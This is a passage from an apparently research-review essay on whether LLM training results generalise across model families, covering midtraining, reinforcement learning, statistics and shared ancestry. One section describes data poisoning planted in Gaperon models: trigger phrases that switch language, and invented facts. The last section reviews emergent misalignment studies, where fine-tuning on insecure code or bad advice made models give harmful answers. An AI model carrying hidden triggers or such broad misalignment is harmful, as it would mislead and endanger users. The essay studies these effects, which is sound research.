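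All these examples came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with general mathematics text. They built two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each from a public collection of web pages, one rich in the four behaviours and one with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both in the same format of question, thought and answer. After training on the first dataset and then reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen, while the second dataset helped little. Since Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both datasets, exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference between their effects.

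Adding these habits was therefore enough to close the gap on Countdown, but Qwen's original advantage may have come from something other than similar text. The experiment also used ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards, so it only indirectly supports the idea that these habits explain the gains from coin-flip rewards.

### More mathematics for Llama

*OctoThinker* asks a similar question about competition mathematics and changes much more of the data. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, it tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell. Qwen2.5-3B wrote steadily longer solutions and improved on every test.

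The researchers first compared collections of mathematical text by training a separate Llama model on 20 billion tokens from each. The models had fairly similar scores before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro improved strongly, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus improved only slightly and kept repeating itself.

They attribute this to the quality of the text. But the collections also differ in size, so Llama was trained on about two passes through FineMath-4plus and about one and a half through MegaMath-Web-Pro. Repetition may have contributed to the difference.

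For the final models, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then made three versions with another 20 billion tokens each. One version got long worked solutions with checking and backtracking, one got short solutions, and the hybrid got both. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter base models before reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
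|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| Hybrid | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

The version with long solutions had the lowest average of the three before reinforcement learning but did best afterward, matching Qwen2.5-3B, with the other two slightly behind. In another test, models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of midtraining had similar base scores, but the one with more midtraining scored higher after reinforcement learning. A base model's score is evidently a poor guide to how much it can gain, so matching two families on starting score doesn't make them equally easy to train.

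The experiment shows that late training can make a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. It doesn't isolate the reason as well as the Countdown experiment does, because the final recipe adds mathematical knowledge, worked solutions, instructions and code at once. Some of the solutions also come from datasets built on GSM8K and MATH, the same sources as two of the tests. The researchers chose these datasets partly for that similarity, so some of the gain may come from practice on very similar problems.

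Researchers have since used OctoThinker as a test model. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) proposes a training method that rewards longer reasoning, tests it on Qwen3 and OctoThinker-3B, and concludes that it works regardless of the underlying model. But OctoThinker is a Llama model that its developers adapted specifically to respond well to reinforcement learning, so a good result on it is weak evidence that the method would work on the original Llama.

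### Different midtraining for the same Olmo

Ettinger and colleagues changed Olmo 3's midtraining data while keeping the earlier training the same. They tried one 100-billion-token mix without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, and another with extra amounts of all three but without general questions or instructions.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
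| General questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, code and worked reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The two specialised models differ by 33 points in mathematics, although both are Olmo 3 models with the same architecture. A researcher who tested a mathematical training method on one could easily get a different result on the other. The effect of the late training data can therefore be as large as many differences between families.

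In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues generated problems that required checking, backtracking and planning, which Gandhi and colleagues had studied. They also generated other reasoning exercises that a program could verify. Adding this material to a training run of 5 billion tokens raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 percent and a Python score from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7.

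They also ran reinforcement learning on two early midtraining versions of Olmo 3. The model with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers, and the researchers infer that it wasn't using backtracking or verification. This agrees with the Llama results, but it comes from only one pair of models, and answer length is an indirect measure of how a model reasons.

Formatting can matter more than content. When the midtraining data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the base model wrote those markers in its answers, and the grading program could not read the answers. The model scored zero on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 percent without the markers and 46.0 percent with a chat format written in ordinary words. The zero therefore reflected a formatting failure, and reinforcement learning that corrected only the format could have looked like a large gain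 in mathematics.

Late training doesn't always have such large effects. Godey and colleagues trained one Gaperon variant, Pepper, on increasing amounts of instruction-style data, including the training sets of some benchmarks. To their surprise, it scored barely higher than the variant with very little such data. The earlier training, the data mix or the learning schedule must affect how much a model gains from midtraining.

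### Planting a behaviour to study safety

Researchers can use the same approach to study behaviour that matters to safety. Data poisoning means planting text in the training data that gives a model a hidden behaviour or a false belief. Godey and colleagues put harmless examples of it into the pretraining data of every Gaperon model, including trigger phrases that make the model switch language and claims about things that don't exist.

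Researchers testing a method for finding hidden behaviour in Gaperon know what there is to find. With an ordinary open-weight model, a failed search could mean that the method is poor or that the model has no hidden behaviour. Gaperon is also closer to normal training than earlier experiments. Godey and colleagues trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, while the two recent studies they compare their work with used at most 500 billion.

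Every Gaperon model was trained on the planted text, so the release includes no matching model trained without it. This is a minor problem for studying the trigger phrases, because a researcher can give the same model a prompt with and without the trigger. It is more serious for subtler effects, such as whether the invented facts changed the model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Testing that would require another model trained without those facts.

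### Cost and size

The cost of these experiments depends mainly on how late in training the change is made. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained two copies of their 32-billion-parameter model at the same time, each for 100 billion tokens on 512 processors, and finished in about a day and a half. At the $2 per processor-hour they assume, one copy costs about $37,000. If cost is proportional to model size and number of tokens, the same run costs about $8,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the same assumptions, the extra training for the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker would also cost about $8,000, and training on the 8.3 million tokens of behaviour-rich text in the Countdown experiment would cost less than a dollar.

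Reinforcement learning is an additional expense and can cost more than the midtraining. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, it took six days with the researchers' faster software, which would cost about $21,000 on the 72 processors listed in their settings.

Changing something at the start of pretraining is far more expensive. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took nearly a million processor-hours, or about $2 million, and a proper comparison needs two such models. The whole Gaperon project, with its three model sizes, took 15 months and more than a million processor-hours. Most researchers therefore change only the late stages and can't tell whether a difference between families began earlier.

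A comparison also needs repeated runs, because two runs on identical data can give different scores. Ettinger and colleagues did two 32-billion-parameter midtraining runs that differed only in random seed, then merged the resulting models. The merged model beat one by 2.9 points in mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points from chance alone. That is small compared with the 33 points between the specialised mixes. But adding instructions and worked reasoning to an earlier mix raised the code score by 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

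To save money, researchers run most of these experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but some results change with size. In OctoThinker, training on long solutions was slightly worse than the alternatives at 1 billion parameters and better at 3 billion. OctoThinker did not apply reinforcement learning to its 8-billion-parameter model, so its claim of parity with Qwen rests on a 3-billion-parameter model. Merging midtraining runs helped Olmo 3 at 32 billion parameters but not in early tests at 7 billion.

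A larger model may also already have skills that a smaller one lacks. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B generally used the four reasoning behaviours more than the 3-billion-parameter Llama did, although it still rarely backtracked. Adding examples of those behaviours might therefore help the larger model less. Similarly, the method in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* beat the standard algorithm on reasoning tests by 7.6 percent with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but by only 2.5 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one.

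Very small models may be too weak to show any effect. Ettinger and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter models scored near chance on many standard tests, whatever data they were trained on. They instead measured how much probability each model gave to correct answers, and checked that this ranked models in much the same order as the standard tests did at larger sizes. They checked this for base models' scores, but the ranking can change after reinforcement learning, as OctoThinker's three versions show.

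## How many model families does a general claim need, and are they independent?

Researchers can learn why two families differ by changing one ingredient of a model's training, but they need a sample of families to estimate how many others would respond like either one. Suppose a method changes the scores of three families by +21, −6 and −6 points (invented numbers that resemble the coin-flip results). A researcher predicting the method's effect on a fourth family has three observations, no matter how many runs were done on each family.

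### Families as the sample

For each family $j$, the effect is the treated model's score minus the score of a control that started from the same base model:

$$d_j = \text{treated}_j - \text{control}_j$$

The subtraction removes most of the difference in general ability, so the researcher compares what the method did to each model. With several seeds per family, $d_j$ is their average, and the effects then vary for two reasons:

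$$\text{variance of } d_j = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_F$ is the standard deviation of the true effects between families, $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between seeds within a family, and $n$ is the number of seeds. Suppose three other effects are +8, +10 and +12, each averaged over three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points. The variance of the three effects is 4, and seeds account for about 9/3 = 3 of it, so the families may hardly differ at all. With effects of +21, −6 and −6, the variance is 243 and seeds still account for only about 3, so nearly all the variation is between families.

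Adding seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from seeds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly points out that variation across repeated runs of one model on one prompt reflects randomness in the responses, not differences across a population.

The right analysis depends on how general the claim is, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains for language models that grade language learners' answers. If the conclusion is about competent models in general, the analysis should treat the models as a random sample and count their disagreements about particular learners as error. The analysis can treat the models as fixed, and leave those disagreements out of the error, if the conclusion is only about the models used.

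For a general claim, the statistical analysis needs to treat the models as a random sample and also include a "random slope", which lets the effect of the experimental conditions vary between models. The spread of these slopes is $\sigma_F$. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reanalysed an experiment with the models as a random sample, but it let only their overall error rates vary and assumed that the conditions had the same effect on all of them. It also warned that six models give a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) included a random slope when it tested whether 14 models, like people, avoid a phrasing because they usually meet a rival one.

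### Predicting the next family

Let $k$ be the number of families, $\bar d$ the mean of their effects and $s$ the standard deviation. The 95 percent prediction interval for one new family, measured with the same number of seeds, is

$$\bar d \pm t_{k-1}\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. It is large when there are few families (4.30 for three) because a few effects give only a rough estimate of the true spread. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new family's distance from the average, and $1/k$ allows for uncertainty about the average.

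The effects +21, −6 and −6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 15.6, so the prediction interval for a fourth family is 3 ± 77, or about −74 to +80 points. The method could help or hurt that family a great deal. For +8, +10 and +12, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2, and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 20, so even three families in close agreement only just support a prediction that a fourth would benefit. A confidence interval for the average effect would be much narrower here, about 5 to 15 points, but it estimates the average over all families, and a particular family can be far from that average.

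A simpler calculation uses only whether the effect appears in each family. If a share $p$ of all families lack it, the chance that three randomly drawn families all show it is $(1-p)^3$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 63 percent. So if all three families show the effect, up to 63 percent of families could still lack it, at 95 percent confidence.

| Families tested | Prediction interval | Share that may lack an effect seen in all of them |
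|---|---|---|
| 2 | mean ± 15.6 s | 78% |
| 3 | mean ± 5.0 s | 63% |
| 5 | mean ± 3.0 s | 45% |
| 8 | mean ± 2.5 s | 31% |
| 30 | mean ± 2.1 s | 10% |

For larger samples in which an event never occurs, statisticians use the rule of three, which estimates the event's highest likely rate by dividing 3 by the sample size. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies the rule to grading. Two graders agreed on all 30 answers in a sample, so their true rate of disagreement is probably no higher than 10 percent.

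The table has no threshold at which a claim becomes general. Adding a third family greatly improves the prediction interval, and five families bring most of the remaining improvement. Showing that exceptions are rare would take about 30 independent families, more than most researchers could find or train. With only three, it is sensible to narrow the claim. *Context Matters* (2026), which compares ways of summarising computer code, limits its conclusions to the three families tested because the effect sizes ranged from negligible to medium.

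Similar results from three model families can still leave a wide prediction interval for a fourth. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied base models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* that give an outdated answer, such as the name of a former chief executive, although they can produce the newer one when the prompt includes a date. Of the questions for which a model could produce the newer answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave the outdated one on 7.1 percent, Mistral-7B on 8.5 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 10.3 percent. The prediction interval for a fourth family of similar size is about 0.7 to 16.6 percent, so the problem could be almost absent there or about twice as common as the average across these three.

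Two other measurements agreed more closely. Across four models, including a smaller Qwen2.5, the share of all questions on which the model preferred the older answer was between 53.0 and 54.4 percent. This agreement is weak evidence, because a model that knew neither name would also prefer the older one about half the time. The other result is stronger. When Hossain and colleagues copied internal activity from the dated prompt into the undated one at the best single layer, they changed 72 to 85 percent of the outdated answers in all four models. The best layer was late in all three families, but its number varied (23 of 28 in both Qwen models, 30 of 32 in Mistral and 31 of 32 in Llama).

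### Why the available families are not a random draw

Both calculations assume that the researcher chose families at random. In practice, researchers use families that developers have released and that fit on their equipment. Kazei worked on a personal computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and tested models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, wanted another family trained on a particular corpus, but the obvious candidate needed too much memory.

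Large, closed and unreleased models are therefore missing from most samples, and so are all future ones. If those models respond differently, the real uncertainty is greater than the formulas give. Choosing test models by a rule fixed in advance stops researchers from picking the ones that give the results they want, but it can't add families that nobody outside a company can train.

### Shared ancestry

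Model families can also be related. Francis Galton noticed the same problem in 1889 in data on human societies. Two societies that share a custom because one learned it from the other are not two independent cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces the problem through anthropology, biology and linguistics. In biology, Felsenstein showed in 1985 that treating related species as independent makes results look more significant than they are.

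If every pair of families has effects with a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ families give only as much information about the average as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, three families are worth 1.5 and eight are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Related families also resemble one another, so $s$ comes out too small (by about 30 percent in this example) and the prediction interval is too narrow. Agreement among them looks most convincing exactly when it deserves a discount.

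The most closely related models share a starting checkpoint. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) points out that JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B were both trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math. A results table with all three would seem to cover three developers, but the models all come from one base model. Later training doesn't erase such a history. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found the stylistic signature of DeepSeek's R1 in two Qwen models trained on R1's answers, and in all twelve models that others had developed from those two.

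A smaller model may be trained on the outputs of a larger one in the same family. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen 3 models partly this way, and Google used an undisclosed teacher model for Gemma 3. Testing three sizes of Qwen 3 is therefore even less like testing three families than it first appears.

Developers also draw on the same web text and on one another's models. Olmo 3 makes this visible because its data is public. Ettinger and colleagues built its pretraining mix largely from the same types of source as other open recipes, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its midtraining data also contains a lot of text that Qwen models wrote or rewrote:

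| Midtraining dataset | Content | Qwen model used | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraneCode | rewritten Python code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0 |
| CraneMath | rewritten mathematical web pages | Qwen3-32B | 5.6 |
| Wiki-to-RCQA | questions about Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0 |
| QwQ reasoning traces | worked solutions | QwQ | 1.9 |
| MegaMatt | rewritten mathematical web pages | Qwen3 | 1.7 |

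Together these make up about 22 percent of the 100 billion tokens, almost exactly as much as the mix takes from Common Crawl. Licensing is part of the reason the developers used Qwen. Llama models had written the original versions of CraneCode, CraneMath and MegaMatt, and a model trained on Llama's output must have "Llama" in its name, so the developers recreated the datasets with Qwen. 22 billion tokens is very little compared with the nearly 6 trillion used in pretraining, but the experiments with specialised mixes showed how strongly midtraining shapes Olmo 3.

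The connection is stronger in post-training. Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. For the 7-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B generated the answers in more than three quarters of the 2.3 million examples it was trained to imitate, and DeepSeek R1 generated many of the rest. In the next stage, the model learned to prefer answers from Qwen3-32B over answers from Qwen3-0.6B. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B also judged the answers to general chat questions. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out imitation examples that mentioned other developers or contained many Chinese characters, which removed the most visible signs of the source models but left their way of reasoning.

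Olmo 3 Think is therefore a poor independent check on a finding about how Qwen reasons. The checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining is a better check, because Olmo 3's training had not yet included any of these datasets. Olmo is probably not unusual in training on another family's outputs. Qwen2.5 models generated 9.3 billion tokens for the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), and *Tracing the Roots* (2026) maps how developers derive popular post-training datasets from one another.

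Linguists who compare languages usually add a term for language family to their statistics, but *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores branches within a family and assumes that languages are as closely related in one family as in another. The better method uses a full family tree, which nobody can draw for language models while most developers keep their data private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether one model was trained independently of another, but they require knowing the order in which one of the models was trained on at least some of its text.

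### Does shared ancestry make models behave alike?

Models from different families can make the same errors, so they are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points) or shared an architecture (by about 8). More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, regardless of which company made them, so better models may be less independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to four closed models from the GPT and Claude families. All four got the same six questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude often made the same mistake with confidence. This result is only suggestive because there were so few questions, and faulty questions could explain some of the shared errors.

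Models can also agree because the task allows little variation. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how 67 models distribute attention over the words of a document. Agreement averaged 0.82 between models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and only slightly less, 0.76, between models from different laboratories with different data. Shared web text could explain this similarity, but so could the structure of language itself. If the structure of language is the cause, a new family would probably agree as well.

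*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that small models from several families arrange categories in a similar way internally. Some of these models had learned from larger teacher models, and the prediction before the test was that this shared ancestry explained the similarity. But two models trained without a teacher, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama, fitted the common arrangement better than either of the Llama models that had one. This rules out teachers as the main cause, but shared web text remains a possible one.

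Model families trained on the same corpus can still give different results. Vera Zúñiga compared four families trained on The Pile, the public dataset behind Pythia. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, using only the last two tokens as context. Zúñiga measured how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever. Pythia with 160 million parameters did so from 43 percent of starting points, GPT-Neo with 125 million from 5 percent, and RWKV and Mamba models of similar size from none. Pythia stayed above 36 percent from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo never exceeded about 5 percent, even at 2.7 billion.

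Pythia and GPT-Neo come from the same laboratory and share a training corpus and the general transformer design, but they behave differently. Vera Zúñiga had promised to withdraw the claim if the two smallest comparable models fell into the same class, which makes the result more credible. The families also differ in tokenizer, data order and training schedule, and the study doesn't identify which of these matters. It also uses a very artificial task, and a few words in the prompt can change the outcome.

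Belonging to the same family doesn't reliably predict that two models will behave alike. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) ranked about 100 tasks by when models learned them. The rankings for the 1- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models had a correlation of 0.43, while the smaller model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with that of Crystal, a model from another project. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested two models from each of five families, and only the Mistral pair behaved consistently alike.

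There is therefore no single value of $\rho$ to put into the formula. A researcher has to ask whether the inherited part of the training could plausibly cause the effect. If Qwen and Olmo 3 Think both show an odd habit in long reasoning, QwQ's million or more worked answers are an obvious possible cause, but those answers can't cause a shared effect that appears early in pretraining.

### How a replication can fail for the wrong reason

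Shared ancestry makes agreement between model families look stronger than it is. Badly matched experiments exaggerate the differences between families, so a researcher who finds no effect in a second family should first check the starting ability, chat template, tuning effort, seeds and model size. The researcher should at least report anything that can't be matched.

A method may fail on a weak model because the model has too little skill to build on. OLMo 2's low starting score in the coin-flip study is open to this objection. If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering each question correctly, 92 percent of its groups of eight answers contain no correct answer to reward. A very strong model can't improve much either, because its score is already near the maximum.

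Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, show one way to adjust for ability. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested saved checkpoints on the original task and on seven unfamiliar test sets. They then predicted each unfamiliar score from the original one and studied the differences between the actual and predicted scores. On some pairs of test sets, these differences were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, so adjusting for ability did not reveal a common pattern. The method needs many checkpoints or models, and three families are far too few for such a prediction.

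Chat templates and other details of wording can hide an effect completely. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews evidence that trivial format changes can move accuracy by up to 76 points. In one case, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models seemed to hold. If a template suits Qwen but makes Llama's answers unreadable to the grading program, Llama scores zero both before and after training, so the measured effect is zero whatever the model has learned.

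Researchers usually put more effort into tuning the first model family they study. They may try ten learning rates on Qwen and then use the best one on Llama, where it may be far too high. Picking the best run also inflates the Qwen result, because even if the learning rate made no difference, the best of ten runs would beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations by chance. Each family should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the best setting should be chosen on questions that aren't in the final test.

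Training data can also suit one model family better than another. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Llama model did no better when trained on text written by Qwen than when trained on its own text, and it did worse on two common-sense and science tests. A method developed with Qwen-written examples might therefore fail on Llama because of the examples.

With too few seeds, model families can appear to disagree even when a method works equally well in all of them. Suppose a method truly adds 5 points in each of three families, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one seed per family, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one family shows no gain or a loss. With three seeds per family, the chance falls to 12 percent. The noise can be much larger. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Boglioni and colleagues report an accuracy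 of 81.8 percent on one unfamiliar test, with a spread of 24.8 points over three runs. Some benchmarks are noisier than others. When Ettinger and colleagues repeatedly tested finished models, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the science test GPQA and 0.25 on the mathematics test MATH.

Researchers can easily overlook differences in model size because they take whichever version is available. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared two ways for a model to remember a user. One uses the user's past messages to train a small add-on to the model, and the other searches those messages for relevant passages. On Qwen3-4B, the add-on was much better at predicting how the user writes, while searching was better at recognising that the user had never mentioned something.

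Only half of this held on Llama-3.1-8B. The add-on's advantage in style nearly disappeared, falling from 0.413 to 0.003 on the study's measure, while the advantage of searching grew from 45.7 to 79.0 percentage points. Deng suggests that Llama's heavier post-training is responsible, but the Llama model is also twice as large and comes from another developer, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Testing a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters would at least have separated the effect of size from that of family.

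Kazei ran such a check by training simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. To count as evidence of self-knowledge, a classifier had to beat others that used only the question. On two sets of trivia questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which was 5.7 and 2.2 times the margin for Qwen3-1.7B. The margin for Qwen3-4B was within 2 points of that for Qwen3-1.7B, so the gap seems to depend on model family rather than size. One possible reason is that Meta post-trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. However, the Llama result comes from a single seed, and a small Qwen model graded the answers.

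In the same study, the internal state helped to predict whether Qwen and Gemma would refuse or give a wrong answer on the study's own set of questions, but for Llama the margin was only 2.2 points, within the noise. On the two trivia sets, a similar classifier for Llama beat the question-only versions by 18 to 25 points. A researcher who had tested only the original questions would have wrongly reported that Llama lacked the signal.

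## Which alignment findings hold across model families?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It makes a good test case because several teams have run similar experiments on different model families and reported different results.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists later demonstrations in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, many of which used bad advice instead of code. Most of these follow-ups measured the effect as the original did, often with very few questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points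 out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers. About 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Insecure code and twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. For the open-weight models they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each part of the model.

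Each version then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The effect is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, which largely cancels out any general damage from fine-tuning on code. Eleven of the open models had two seeds, and Llama-3.1-8B had one.

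| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | one |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | both |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | one |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | none |
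| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | one |

The other five models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore report consistent emergent misalignment in only two of the twelve models. That count depends heavily on the cut-off for significance. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B (about 1.5 against 1.1), but it was not counted because the p-value for its first seed was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off.

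They attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average by that checkpoint, so stopping there would have avoided most of the harm with little loss of performance on the task. Overtraining explains when misalignment appears better than it explains which models develop it, since most of the open models received the same amount of training and stayed aligned.

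Schreiber and Goldstein offer size as an explanation for the differences between models. Across the twelve open models and GPT-4o, larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67. But size and family are hard to separate in this sample. The only open models above 200 billion parameters come from DeepSeek and Qwen, the largest Llama has 70 billion, and there is no small DeepSeek model for comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that family could be responsible for the trend. They also used an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size because OpenAI has not published it.

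Post-training also seems to affect the gap, though not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek's base model had about half the gap of its post-trained version, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a larger gap than its Instruct version. With two seeds each, these differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to treat one checkpoint as representative of its family.

### A benchmark that chose its models by a rule

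Domingues and colleagues chose their main test models by a rule fixed in advance. They used the most recent dense, instruction-tuned open-weight model with 4 to 70 billion parameters, as of September 2026, from each of four families in which earlier studies had shown emergent misalignment. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model.) They also added four older Qwen and Gemma models to cover a range of sizes.

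They fine-tuned each of the eight models on thirteen datasets, including insecure code, incorrect financial advice and wrong mathematics. To measure the results, they used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and giving dangerous information, and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. If $r$ is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it does afterwards, the shift is

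$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If an unwanted behaviour rises from 20 to 60 percent, its shift is 0.5, because it rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The table gives each model's average shift over the behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Why chosen | Average shift | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | rule | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | rule | 0.306 | −1.7 |
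| Qwen3-8B | size | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | size | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | size | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | size | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | rule | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | rule | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The effect in the four models chosen by the rule ranges from almost none to very large. A 95 percent prediction interval for a fifth family, calculated from those four, would cover every possible value from no shift to the maximum. Models from one developer also differ a lot. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B shifted by 0.236 and its newer Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, so someone who reasonably concluded in 2025 that Qwen models are susceptible would have predicted the 2026 result poorly.

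Without the rule, a researcher could easily have left out Qwen3.8-27B as a failed experiment. Its result may still reflect LoRA more than the model, because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA didn't modify the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. Training did converge, but full fine-tuning might produce a larger effect. Ministral's score may instead overstate its misalignment. The model lost capability and many of its answers became incoherent, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain error. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training seed.

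The rule starts from families where someone had already found the effect, which makes a high average more likely. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models, including both models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, appears in both studies. It showed no misalignment after training on insecure code in the first study but had the second-largest shift in the other. Its family and size are the same in both, so the difference must come from the training data, the training settings or the measure.

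The data probably matters most. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all twelve open models became significantly misaligned on the same test. Part of that increase is less surprising because both the medical advice and some of the test concern human safety. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, seven of the twelve got worse. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code induced little misalignment. The eight models they trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about insecure code in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and their main results differ largely because twelve of Domingues and colleagues' thirteen datasets contain something other than insecure code.

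The format of the training data affects how misaligned a model becomes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. In every model and dataset they tried, the code version produced less misalignment, by 52.5 percent on average. A researcher who trained Qwen on advice and Llama on code could easily mistake the effect of format for a difference between model families.

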